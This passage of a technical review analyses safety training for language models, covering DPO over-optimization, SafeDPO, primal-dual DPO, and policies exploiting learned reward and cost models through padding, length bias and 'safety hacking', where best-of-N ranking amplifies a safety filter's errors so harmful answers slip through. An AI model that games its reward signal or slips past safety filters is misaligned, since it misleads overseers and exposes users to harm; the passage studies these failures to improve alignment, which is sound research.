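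The researchers blame the training objective, which leaves too much undetermined. The loss depends only on how the odds within each pair change. A policy that doubles the probability of the preferred answer w and leaves the rejected answer l alone gets exactly the same loss as one that halves w and quarters l. In the second case the lost probability has gone to other answers, which no annotator compared with anything. In their experiments the preferred answers became less likely during training. Win rates improved at the start of this decline, so some of it is harmless and may even be necessary, but win rates dropped once the decline passed a certain point.

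So a DPO policy contains a preference model, whose mistakes appear directly in the policy's answers. One familiar mistake is relying on length, a simple feature that correlates with what annotators prefer, and the smallest policies did this most. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance, but over-optimization remained and may have got worse.

Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had any clear relationship with the win rate, so these ordinary training statistics were of little use for predicting a decline. Model size and the choice of loss did affect the decline. Win rates fell almost at once for the 1-billion-parameter models, while the largest models trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results come from one task and one family of models, though the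 team saw similar trends with a Gemma model and with Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data.

A DPO baseline's performance also peaks during training and then declines, which complicates the comparison between blended and separate labels. Du and colleagues trained their DPO-type methods for three passes through the data. If performance peaked as early as it did for summarization, some of those policies were well past their best, and a ranking of the finished policies would partly measure which one had declined least.

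### SafeDPO and the merged label

SafeDPO, which Kim and others published in 2025, combines the helpfulness and safety labels into one before training. As Du and colleagues describe it, the method reverses a helpfulness ranking if the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe. It then runs DPO on the resulting rankings, so it trains one model instead of the three that Safe RLHF trains.

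This kind of merging works well on the earlier example of H (detailed and harmful), A (safe and useful) and S (a refusal). A and S both beat H because H is unsafe, and A beats S because A is more helpful. A single score can represent the resulting ranking of A, S, H. Every pair follows the same rule, so there is no hidden context to average over.

The merged label also has an advantage over a cost model when a harmful answer like M appears in the training data, because the annotator's safety label determines which answer in the pair is preferred, regardless of what a cost model would have predicted. For answers outside the data, the policy has to generalize and can make the same sort of mistake as a cost model.

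Pairs in which both answers are unsafe are a bigger difficulty, and they made up 44% of the first-round Safe RLHF pairs. Labeling them by helpfulness teaches the policy to prefer the more useful of two harmful answers. If the developer drops them instead, the policy learns nothing about degrees of harm. Safe RLHF's separate harmlessness rankings cover these pairs.

There is little evidence on how SafeDPO compares with constrained methods. Du and colleagues reran it and found it substantially worse than their own method, but they left out a round of supervised fine-tuning from the original recipe so that every method would start from the same model. They also kept SafeDPO's original learning rate, which is one thirtieth of the rate they used for their own method. SafeDPO's poor result in this comparison is therefore weak evidence about merged labels in general.

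### Primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues' own method keeps the helpfulness and harm labels apart but has no explicit reward model. It trains a first policy, π_r, with DPO on the helpfulness rankings, and the implicit reward of π_r stands in for R. The final policy π is supposed to be the best one for R − λC. Solving that condition for C gives, apart from a constant for each prompt,

C(y) = (β/λ) · log(π_r(y)/π(y)).

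An answer has a high implicit cost if the final policy π is much less likely to give it than the helpfulness-only policy. The second stage trains π directly by fitting these implicit costs to the harm rankings with a Bradley–Terry model.

Du and colleagues prove that, for any given λ, this procedure has the same set of optimal solutions as fitting separate reward and cost models and then maximizing R − λC, assuming exact fits and exact optimization. The method therefore saves memory but does not remove errors. If a cost model fitted to those rankings would have scored M as safe, the implicit cost will too.

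To set the zero point of the cost, the theoretical version of the algorithm has people judge several times whether each sampled answer is safe, then estimates the answer's cost from their votes. Collecting these votes is expensive, so the experiments use two substitutes. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the λ = 2 policy and adjusts λ for 20 more training steps, using the released Beaver unified cost model to measure the policy's cost.

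Du and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model built on Llama 2 and trained it on about 27,000 helpfulness comparisons from the Beijing group's data. They compared their method with DPO trained only on harm rankings, SafeDPO, Beaver-v3, two methods by Wachi and others, and the method by Huang and others that calculates λ in advance. They scored the answers with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models, and separately with GPT-4.

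On test prompts from the same dataset, the Beaver models ranked the fixed-λ policies below Beaver-v3, about level with one of the Wachi methods, and above almost all the others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, they ranked the new method above every competitor, including Beaver-v3. GPT-4 judged only the first set of prompts, and it also ranked Beaver-v3 highest.

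Most scores appear only in charts, but two ablations come with numbers. With λ fixed at 3, the policy scored 10.60 on harmlessness (the cost with its sign reversed) and 0.14 on helpfulness. When the team trained the first-stage policy on only 1% of the helpfulness comparisons (fewer than 300), the scores were 12.12 and −0.69. Removing 99% of the helpfulness data therefore lowered measured helpfulness by less than one point. Perhaps the safety-heavy test prompts barely measure helpfulness, or the released judge isn't sensitive to it.

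The other ablation varied the cost limit for the adjustable-λ version. At the limit Du and colleagues adopted, 1.495, that policy scored −3.05 on harmlessness and −9.96 on helpfulness. Raising the limit by 0.005, to 1.5, raised measured helpfulness by 5.7 points, to −4.26. Both policies were far worse than the fixed-λ one on both scales, yet Du and colleagues describe the adjustable version as significantly better. The tabulated figures may come from different runs, but as printed they do not support the claim that adjusting λ helps.

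The comparison doesn't include DPO trained on overall labels. It also has no result for the helpfulness-only policy, although the first stage of the method produces that policy. The experiment compares ways of using separate labels, and SafeDPO is the only method that merges them.

### Single-label baselines in Safe RLHF-V

The image-and-text study, *Safe RLHF-V*, includes DPO and PPO policies trained on one kind of label. It started from Qwen2-VL and two versions of LLaVA, all open models with about 7 billion parameters, and trained them on BeaverTails-V, its own dataset with separate helpfulness and safety labels. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of its starting model, so a 50% win rate means no change.

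For LLaVA-1.5 on the team's own test set, DPO on helpfulness labels made the model much less safe, with a safety win rate of 23.5%. The safety win rate was 79.3% for DPO on safety labels and 95.7% for PPO on safety labels. The constrained policy had win rates of 57.9% on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. DPO on safety labels was safer than the constrained policy on all five test sets, but the constrained policy improved on the starting model in both safety and helpfulness on all five.

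The constrained policy's advantage over helpfulness-only DPO was less consistent. On the VLSBench test set, both policies won 81.4% on helpfulness, but the constrained policy won 61.1% on safety, compared with 44.1% for helpfulness-only DPO. On the SPA-VL test set, helpfulness-only DPO was more helpful, winning 69.2% to the constrained policy's 61.3%. Helpfulness-only DPO was about as safe as the starting model, while the constrained policy was safer, winning 62.0% on safety.

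These baselines are easy to beat on balance, because each one trained on labels that covered only half of the goal. A model trained on a blended label would be a fairer comparison, but the team didn't train one. They did compare fixed weights with an adjustable multiplier, λ, on Qwen2-VL. With the multiplier, the policy reached win rates of about 70% on both qualities, whatever the starting value of λ. With fixed weights, the results depended heavily on the weight chosen, and the model produced gibberish at the extremes. As in the 2023 sweep of fixed weights, the larger weights may also have meant harder optimization. The team also found that the multiplier could make the model collapse unless they capped it.

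With separate labels, cost was harder to learn than reward. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, barely above chance. With 30,000, the reward model reached 86.3% and the cost model 80.4%. A developer who splits a small set of labels equally between the two may get a good reward model and a poor cost model.

### Judges that share labels with the policy

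Du and colleagues and the University of Massachusetts rerun of Safe RLHF both used the Beaver reward and cost models as judges for their main results. The 2026 study of robust general utility used the Beaver reward model.

A judge that learned from the same labels as the policy's cost model can miss exploitation of mistakes in those labels. Suppose the learned cost is the sum of three independent parts: real harm (variance 4), mistakes from the labels (variance 1), and the cost model's own mistakes (variance 1). Optimization lowers each part in proportion to its variance. If training lowers the learned cost by 3 points, 2 points are a real reduction in harm, half a point comes from exploiting the labels' mistakes, and half a point comes from exploiting the model's own.

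A judge trained on the same labels will inherit their mistakes, so it will detect only half of the exploitation and score the improvement at 2.5 points. If a rival policy trained on different labels reduced real harm by 2.2 points, the judge would score it at 2.2, and it would lose the comparison despite being safer.

Beaver-v3 is connected to the first-round reward and cost models by more than shared labels. It descends from Beaver-v1, which was trained against them. When Du and colleagues score Beaver-v3 with those models, they use a score that part of its training was designed to raise.

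Such judges also favor separate models over blended ones for a reason unrelated to mistakes. The two Beaver models score answers on exactly the two standards that Safe RLHF trains on, whereas a blended policy trains on overall judgments. If annotators sensibly preferred a slightly less helpful answer because it was much safer, the Beaver reward model gives the blended policy a lower score for following that preference, and neither Beaver score measures the overall judgment that justified it.

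It's hard to say how much this bias matters in practice. In Du and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rated Beaver-v3 the best policy on the dataset's own prompts, as the Beaver models did, so shared mistakes can't fully explain its lead. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are unlike the training prompts, the same Beaver models ranked Beaver-v3 below the new method. GPT-4 is a poor judge of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, though, because its scores for the two rose and fell together, much as GPT-4o-mini's did in the Massachusetts rerun.

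GPT-4 and related models aren't always independent judges either. *Safe RLHF-V* justifies its labelling method by citing evidence that GPT-4o labels as accurately as people do, which suggests that GPT-4o supplied many of the labels. If so, GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and a policy that had learned its quirks would look better than it was.

Safety filters built by other companies could serve as outside judges of harm, but only some catch enough unsafe answers. Ji and colleagues tested several on their own data. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the answers labelled unsafe, Google's Perspective API caught 11%, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 5%. A filter that misses nearly all unsafe answers would make every policy look safe. Even with Llama Guard 2, people would need to check a sample of the answers it passes, especially those from policies trained hardest against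 a cost model.

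## Exploitation of the helpfulness reward model

In Safe RLHF, a policy can exploit the reward model as well as the cost model, so a better cost model would still leave the reward model open to exploitation. A policy that exploited it would give padded, overconfident or merely well-formatted answers that score as more helpful than they are. Dai and colleagues didn't measure whether moving harm into its own model makes this harder. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that separated or limited other factors, such as length, and checked the results against a standard outside the training scores.

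### What changes when harm moves out

Training separate reward and cost models gives the reward model cleaner labels. If each annotator independently gets a fraction e of the rankings wrong, two annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Under this assumption, the agreement rates from the first round of Safe RLHF imply error rates of about 19% for helpfulness rankings and 26% for overall rankings. The reward model also learns a single criterion, which avoids the Borda-count problem that arises when labels reflecting different criteria are pooled.

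Cleaner labels seem to help. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* added 15% label noise to the training data of one of its preference models, and every training method it tried reached a lower gold score. But clean labels did not prevent exploitation. In the paper's main experiments, the gold model supplied all the labels, which made them more consistent than human annotators' labels could be, and most of the policies still over-optimized. Gao and colleagues found the same with the same design.

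Judging harm separately also removes a safeguard from the reward model. Overall preference judgments can penalize an answer for dangerous detail, but helpfulness rankings leave harm aside, so the reward model correctly scores a detailed harmful answer above a safe one. This isn't exploitation, because the harmful answer is more helpful to the person asking. But on dangerous prompts, training on the reward model pushes the policy toward harmful answers, and only the cost model counteracts this.

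Separating harm from helpfulness also leaves biases toward length and style in place. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *ODIN* that human raters tend to prefer longer answers and that RLHF makes answers longer, especially when the goal is helpfulness. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites research showing that complexity and assertiveness can also sway people's preferences. Because these biases are in the labels, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still have them. Gao and colleagues treat this as a second source of over-optimization, in which labelers choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

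On harmless prompts, the cost model gives the policy little reason to avoid these faults. Suppose the reward model overrates a padded answer by half a point compared with an equally good short one, and both have the same cost. In the version of the objective that Dai and colleagues implemented, the cost cancels, and the ideal policy raises the odds of the padded answer by a factor of

e^(2 · 0.5 / (β(1 + λ))).

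With β at 0.1, that is about 22,000 when λ is 0, 150 when λ is 1 and 12 when λ is 3. A larger λ weakens the incentive to pad, but it weakens the incentive for real helpfulness just as much. Progress on safety lowers λ, which strengthens the incentive to pad.

### Taking length out of the score

Chen and colleagues split a preference score in two to deal with length. Their model has a quality output Q and a length output L, and the sum Q + L has to predict the annotators' choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An additional loss term,

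|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length),

pushes Q toward zero correlation with the number of tokens (word fragments) in an answer, and L toward perfect correlation. Another term discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The team then discarded L and trained the policy on Q alone.

Chen and colleagues used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. They tested the standard preference model and the quality score on held-out pairs.

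| Score | Correlation with length | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model | 0.45 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality output Q | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer one would have been nearly as accurate as the standard model. The quality score lost about one point of accuracy and almost all of its correlation with length. Even so, it was wrong more often than right when annotators preferred the shorter answer, possibly because the team calculated the correlation across answers to many prompts, so the score could still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

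The policies started from Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on Llama 2, and GPT-4 compared their answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. GPT-4 also favors long answers, so policies were compared only at similar average lengths. At averages of 210 tokens and above (Vicuna's average was 220), policies trained on the quality score always did better than those trained on the standard score, even though the search over training settings was larger for the standard score and included a cap on extreme scores and a penalty on length. Eight college students also preferred the quality-score policies' answers at each matched length, though each comparison used only 60 prompts.

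The length penalty, which works like reward shaping, improved results, but less than the split score did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes only a linear relationship between score and length, while their training also removed the rank correlation. They ran fewer experiments with the penalty, so this comparison is less thorough than the main one.

ODIN is good evidence that a developer can reduce exploitation by separating out the feature that a policy exploits, but it applies only partly to Safe RLHF. A computer can count length exactly, whereas measuring harm requires a learned model, which can make mistakes. Chen and colleagues also discarded the length score, so the policy had nothing to gain from it, while Safe RLHF keeps the cost model in the training signal. Most importantly, nothing in Safe RLHF's training stops the reward model from learning to favor length. This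 evidence suggests that separating length from helpfulness would reduce that problem, but separating harm would not. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of exploitation to future work.

### Penalizing or constraining the exploitable part

ODIN works only if the developer already knows that length is the problem. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find the exploitable features inside the reward model. They collect answers from a policy before and after RLHF and train a new reward model to tell the two sets apart, which recovers roughly what RLHF rewarded. In tests where the original reward model was known, its scores and the new model's had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89.

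The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The reconstructed score is a sum of contributions from these features. Beigi and colleagues use a few hundred answers that exploit the original score to flag any feature whose average contribution on them is at least two standard deviations above normal. The flagged contributions add up to R_hack, and the rest add up to R_clean.

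For a policy that wrote overly long responses, the method flagged 22 features: eight for wordy elaboration, six for repeating a point, five for needless caveats and three for padding with lists. Excessive length therefore involves several behaviors, and a rule against one could leave the others in place.

The team then retrained the policy in four ways. One used only R_clean. Another subtracted R_hack with a fixed weight η, as reward shaping does with cost:

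maximize E[R_clean − η · R_hack].

A third put a limit ε on R_hack and enforced it with an adjustable multiplier, as Safe RLHF does with cost:

maximize E[R_clean] subject to E[R_hack] ≤ ε.

The last sampled 16 answers to each prompt, picked the one with the best penalized score and fine-tuned the policy on it. All of the runs restricted how far the policy could move or trained it only on its own answers. The first two columns below come from a gold-model test, the third from a test of excessive length and the last from a test of excessive caution.

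| Training run | Gold score | Learned score minus gold score | Wins at matched length | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| R_clean only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Limit on R_hack | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

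Safe RLHF's experiments did not measure the gap between learned and gold scores. Ordinary PPO reached a learned score of 5.38 (the gold score plus the gap), while the policy trained with a fixed penalty reached only 4.79 but had a higher gold score. Dropping R_hack alone closed two thirds of the gap. The penalized policy also refused slightly more of the harmful prompts (91.2% against 89.8%), so its higher gold score did not come from becoming less safe.

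The fixed penalty and the limit did about equally well. Beigi and colleagues give no error bars, and the differences are too small to favor either method. The duality theorem predicts a tie like this when the weight is well chosen, and these results don't suggest that an adjustable multiplier makes the score harder to exploit. The comparison between methods also isn't fully consistent, because the paper ranks fine-tuning on selected answers last overall, but that method has the highest win rate at matched length.

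IR3 limits the part of a score that rises without any gain in quality. A cost model measures harm, and an answer full of repetition and needless caveats can be harmless, so a limit on harm does not lower its inflated helpfulness score. IR3 could in principle be applied to Safe RLHF's reward model, but it needs examples of exploitation first. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds of exploitation.

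### Limits on the reward itself

Safe RLHF limits the average cost but not the average reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constraints to stop each reward score from rising past the point where it is useful. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other text-quality measures as a proxy for true quality.

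Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each score alone, without a KL penalty, repeating each run five times. In both cases quality rose and then fell. Each score covered a single narrow criterion and had no conflicting labels, so having one criterion did not prevent over-optimization. This is weaker evidence about helpfulness than it seems, because neither score was a preference model. Neither was meant to capture everything the evaluation measured, so some decline was likely however accurate the scores were.

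Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the best combination of the two scores differed from the two turning points measured separately. If helpfulness and harm interact in the same way, the point at which a reward model becomes unreliable depends on the cost model paired with it, so a safe stopping point found for one score alone could be wrong when both are used. The researchers also note that stopping training early works poorly with several scores, because the scores can fail at different times. A Safe RLHF policy might start to exploit its reward model long before its cost reaches the limit.

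Their remedy has several versions. In one, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while each average score meets a target θ:

minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[R_i] = θ_i for every score i.

Each target is the estimated score beyond which true quality starts to fall, and learned multipliers set each reward model's weight. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this kind of constraint improved quality. Finding the targets requires measuring true quality, either across several training runs or repeatedly within a single run. A developer could put the same kind of ceiling on one blended score, so the method doesn't require separate models.

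*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tests a baseline that limits the average score from a single preference model, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. To choose the limit, the team trained several policies without a KL penalty, found where the gold score began to fall and took the most cautious value. During training, the learned score stayed near the limit as intended, but the gold score kept changing and answer lengths varied unpredictably. A policy can keep the same average score while replacing good answers with ones that the model overrates, so a steady score doesn't guarantee steady quality.

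A competing team built this baseline as a variant of the original method. They replaced the function that kept the multiplier in range because training had too few steps for the multiplier to adjust. The baseline tests whether a ceiling works on a single score, but it doesn't test whether two scores would be harder to exploit than one.

The same paper links the preference model's errors to answers unlike its training data. The researchers classed an answer as unsupported if it contained a token that would almost never appear at that point in the training data. They compared the policy's answers with the starting model's and checked which one the gold model preferred. Across three runs, the preference model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported answers, but on 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

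This counts against the idea that separation protects the reward model. Safe RLHF's helpfulness rankings cover the same pairs as overall rankings would, so its reward model has the same gaps in coverage as a blended model, and the policy can move into them just as easily. The paper's own method uses a single score and keeps the policy out of these gaps by assigning a very low value to unsupported tokens. Policies trained this way kept improving in gold score at KL distances where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline.

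### Several models of the same criterion

An ensemble of reward models is a rival remedy that keeps a single criterion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies it with the gold-model design. The developer trains several preference models on the same labels and combines their scores so that the policy gains little from an answer that only some of them like. The worst-case version takes the lowest score:

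R(y) = min{R_1(y), …, R_k(y)}.

A less conservative version averages the models' scores and subtracts a multiple of their variance. Both versions work best when the models make different mistakes.

The behavior-supported regularization paper tested both the worst-case and variance-based versions with four models that differed only in their random seeds. Both still over-optimized, and the paper's explanation is that all four models can overrate the same unfamiliar answers. The variance-based version also let answers grow to nearly the maximum length, as ordinary PPO did, while the worst-case version produced shorter ones.

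The team also ran a test without a gold model, using GPT-4o to judge policies trained from Alpaca-7B. The preference model ranked 82.94% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the first-round Safe RLHF reward model, though on different data. Ordinary PPO had an Elo score of 1,182 after 79 training steps, slightly above the starting model's 1,178, but fell to 1,164 after 158 steps while its learned score kept rising. The worst-case ensemble scored 1,202 and then 1,195, which avoided most of the decline but brought no further improvement. The team's own method went from 1,225 to 1,254. Good accuracy on held-out pairs did not prevent the decline under ordinary PPO, which is a reason to doubt that the modest accuracy gain from separate labels would prevent it.

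*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes another way to keep one criterion. The reward model learns to fit the annotators' choices while giving low scores to answers that a policy selects by sampling several and keeping the high-scoring ones. This targets overrated answers directly, whereas an ensemble relies on disagreement between its models to detect them.

An ensemble of two blended models needs about as much memory as Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, so it would be a fairer baseline than a single blended model. Neither the ensemble nor the separate models would fix a bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. A developer could combine the two approaches by training several reward models and several cost models, then using the lowest reward and the highest cost for each answer.

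## Exploitation of the cost model

A cost model can fail in opposite directions. If it scores a harmful answer as safe, the policy gets the full reward for helpfulness and no penalty for the harm. If it assigns very low costs to refusals and other empty answers, the policy can score higher by saying little than by being useful. Changes that reduce one of these errors often increase the other.

### Small errors in a safety filter

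*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that a safety model that wrongly passes one answer in a hundred can let harmful answers reach users much more often than that when a reward model chooses among the answers that pass.

They study a constrained version of best-of-N that samples N answers to a prompt, discards every answer that a learned safety model scores below a cutoff, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. If no answer passes, it returns nothing. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an answer that passed the safety model but breaks the true safety standard.

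Exploitation takes two steps. The safety model first accepts some harmful answers, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The reward model then ranks one of those answers above all the safe ones, and drawing more samples can make that more likely. They call this amplification.

For any reward score t, let S(t) be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let U(t) be the same probability for a harmful answer. If at least one harmful accepted answer scores above t and no safe accepted answer does, the system has to return a harmful one. The probability of a harmful selection is therefore at least

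(1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N.

Suppose that no safe answer that passes the filter can score above t, and that 1% of samples are harmful answers that pass and score above t. The chance of selecting a harmful answer is then at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

Safe answers don't need a hard ceiling for this to happen. Harmful selections become certain as N grows if there is a rising sequence of scores t_N for which

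N · S(t_N) → 0 and N · U(t_N) → ∞.

N · S(t_N) is the average number of safe accepted answers above the bar in a batch of N samples, and N · U(t_N) is the average number of harmful ones. The condition holds when safe answers run out at high reward scores and harmful ones still appear. If the harmful answers run out instead, the probability of selecting one falls toward zero. The filter's error rate affects how many samples this takes, but it doesn't change the result when one group clearly continues to higher reward scores than the other.

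For example, a reward model meets the condition if its errors are normally distributed with a wider spread on harmful accepted answers than on safe ones, and the true rewards stay within a fixed range. A developer could easily end up with such a model if the training data included few harmful answers that look safe.

Good average accuracy does not prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a prompt that has only two possible answers. The policy gives the harmful one with probability ε. The safety model scores that answer exactly at the cutoff b, so it passes the filter, and the reward model overrates it by ξ. Both models score the safe answer correctly. The root-mean-square errors of the safety and reward models are then b√ε and ξ√ε, which both shrink to zero as ε does. But best-of-N sampling returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens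 with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.001 and b is 0.95, the safety model's error is only 0.03, yet about 3,000 samples make a harmful selection 95% likely. Even a tiny ξ is enough, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the reward scores.

### Exposure and competition

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the effect with three kinds of answer: safe answers that the filter accepted (39% of samples), harmful answers that it accepted (1%), and answers that it correctly rejected (60%). The true reward was 0.8 for the accepted safe answers and 0.2 for the accepted harmful ones. The researchers added random errors to the learned rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the accepted safe answers and 1.0 for the accepted harmful ones.

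With one sample, 2.3% of the returned answers were harmful. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were harmful, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept the harmful share near its starting level, so the reward model's ranking caused the rise. When harmful and harmless answers had the same error spread, harmful selections disappeared by 32 samples. When the spread for harmful answers was 0.6, 69.7% of selections were harmful at 8,192 samples.

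The effect was much smaller in the experiment with real models. The prompts were 714 harmful requests from three public test sets, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, wrote 256 answers to each. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, accepting those it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The released first-round reward model from Safe RLHF (Beaver) ranked the accepted answers, and a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the test sets, identified the harmful ones.

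The team split the harmful selections into two types. In exposure, every accepted answer in the batch is harmful, so the reward model cannot select a safe one. In competition, the batch has both safe and harmful accepted answers, and a harmful one has the highest reward. The table's percentages are out of the cases in which the filter accepted at least one answer.

| Filter | Reward model | Harmful at N = 1 | Harmful at N = 256 | From exposure, N = 256 | From competition, N = 256 |
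|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With one sample, no answers compete, so every harmful selection comes from exposure. Larger batches nearly always include a safe accepted answer, so exposure almost disappears. With the Beaver reward model, however, harmful selections from competition increase by more than those from exposure fall. The overall rise in harmful selections is modest, at 4.3 points with Llama Guard and 2.7 with ShieldGemma, Google's safety filter. The ShieldGemma figures have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so that rise could be partly chance, although using the same prompts at both batch sizes makes the comparison more precise than those errors suggest.

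Among the accepted answers, those with the highest Beaver scores tended to be harmful. When Skywork, a general-purpose preference model, scored the same answers with the same filter decisions, the highest-scoring accepted answers tended to be safe.

This can happen even when Beaver's scores are accurate, because helpfulness rankings leave harm aside. The theorem depends only on the learned scores, so an accurate helpfulness model can meet its condition as easily as an exploited one. Moving harm out of the reward model could therefore make false acceptances more dangerous, because a general preference model might give some of them lower scores.

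The Skywork result fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. The two reward models differ in their data, their base models and their age, and Wachi and colleagues didn't set out to compare blended and separate scores. A proper test would be to train a helpfulness model and an overall preference model on the same pairs, then apply the same filter to both.

The experiment also depends heavily on the HarmBench classifier. A selection counts as harmful only when that classifier disagrees with Llama Guard, so some of the counted failures may be the classifier's mistakes. Wachi and colleagues also had gpt-5-mini rate the returned answers on a scale that penalizes both harm and uselessness. With the Beaver model, those ratings fell as N grew, while the learned reward rose. All the prompts were adversarial, so the percentages do not estimate harm in ordinary use.

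### From filtering to training

Safe RLHF doesn't use a hard filter, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The best-of-N experiments also left the policy unchanged, and Wachi and colleagues limit their claims to independent samples that the system filters once. They expect that methods that repeatedly steer new answers toward high scores, such as reinforcement learning, could amplify filter errors more strongly, but they don't test this.

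A trained policy responds to the size of a reward difference, whereas best-of-N responds only to which answer scores higher. Suppose a harmful answer and a safe one have the same measured cost. Under the objective that Dai and colleagues implemented, with λ at 1, a reward lead of 0.01 raises the harmful answer's odds by only about 10%, but a lead of 0.5, as in the padding example, raises them about 150-fold. If the harmful answer started at a probability of 1% and the safe one at 99%, the harmful answer would end at about 60%. Best-of-N would need about 91 samples to return the harmful answer that often.

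Training adds another way to exploit the cost model. A filter treats all answers that pass the cutoff the same, but subtracting λC rewards the policy for lowering the cost of an answer that already passes. The policy can gain from a harmful answer that the cost model scores extremely low, even if its reward is ordinary. But pushing costs well below zero could help if most false acceptances are close to the cutoff. The best-of-N experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

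Dai and colleagues suggest adding checks before and after the model answers. A check on the finished answer is a safety filter. If the system also samples several answers and ranks them by reward, it matches the set-up that Wachi and colleagues studied. The checking model would need to make different mistakes from the cost model, or answers that training had selected for falsely low costs would also pass the check.

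Limiting how far the system can concentrate on high-scoring answers reduces amplification. Let κ be the harmful share of the accepted answers before any ranking. Wachi and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing among accepted answers, the harmful share differs from κ by at most

√(χ² · κ(1 − κ)),

where χ² is the divergence between the answers the method returns and the original accepted answers, the same measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used in place of the KL penalty.

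Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which caps the learned reward and then samples accepted answers in proportion to how far they exceed a threshold. The bound on the share of harmful answers no longer depends on N. In the simulation, where κ is 2.5%, the formula guarantees a harmful share of at most about 34%, and the measured share stayed at or below 2.4%. The method can't remove harmful answers that were already in the accepted set. With the Skywork reward model, it returned harmful answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N, because it made less use of Skywork's ranking, which favored safe answers.

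### How accurate the cost models were

The amount of contamination depends on the cost model's accuracy. Safe RLHF's cost models put 95.62% of answers on the correct side of zero in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The unified cost model reached 85.83%.

This drop alone doesn't show that policies were exploiting the cost model, because each round had its own model, prompts and test answers. The harmful answers that remained in later rounds were also probably harder to spot. A better test would apply the first-round cost model to the second-round answers, which came from a policy trained against it. If its accuracy fell well below the 84.54% that a newly trained model reached on the same answers, and most of the extra errors were harmful answers judged safe, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

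Accuracy also treats accepting a harmful answer and rejecting a safe one as equal errors, though their consequences are very different. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test answers are harmful and the cost model misclassifies 140 answers, roughly the third-round error rate. It could be accepting anywhere from none to 70% of the harmful answers. If half the mistakes were on harmful answers, it would accept 70 of them, and they would make up about 9% of the answers it accepted.

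A policy can find answers that the cost model misjudges even if the model gets no worse. Training uses the size of the cost as well as its sign, so the order of answers on the same side of zero also matters. The cost models' accuracy at ranking answers by harm stayed between 74% and 76% in all three rounds.

### Labels in place of comparisons

Pandit and colleagues blame some of the cost model's errors on the harmlessness rankings. In their worked example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently rate a second safe answer as slightly more harmful. Pandit and colleagues calculate that with five answers to the prompt, the ranking terms outweigh the safety labels by two to one and the second answer's cost settles at about +0.1, which marks it as harmful.

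That result leaves out most of the safety terms in Safe RLHF's loss. If the same example includes one label term for each ranking term, the second answer's cost settles at −0.45, halfway between the first answer's cost and zero. The example also assumes that all ten comparisons involve the same two answers, although five answers to a prompt form ten different pairs.

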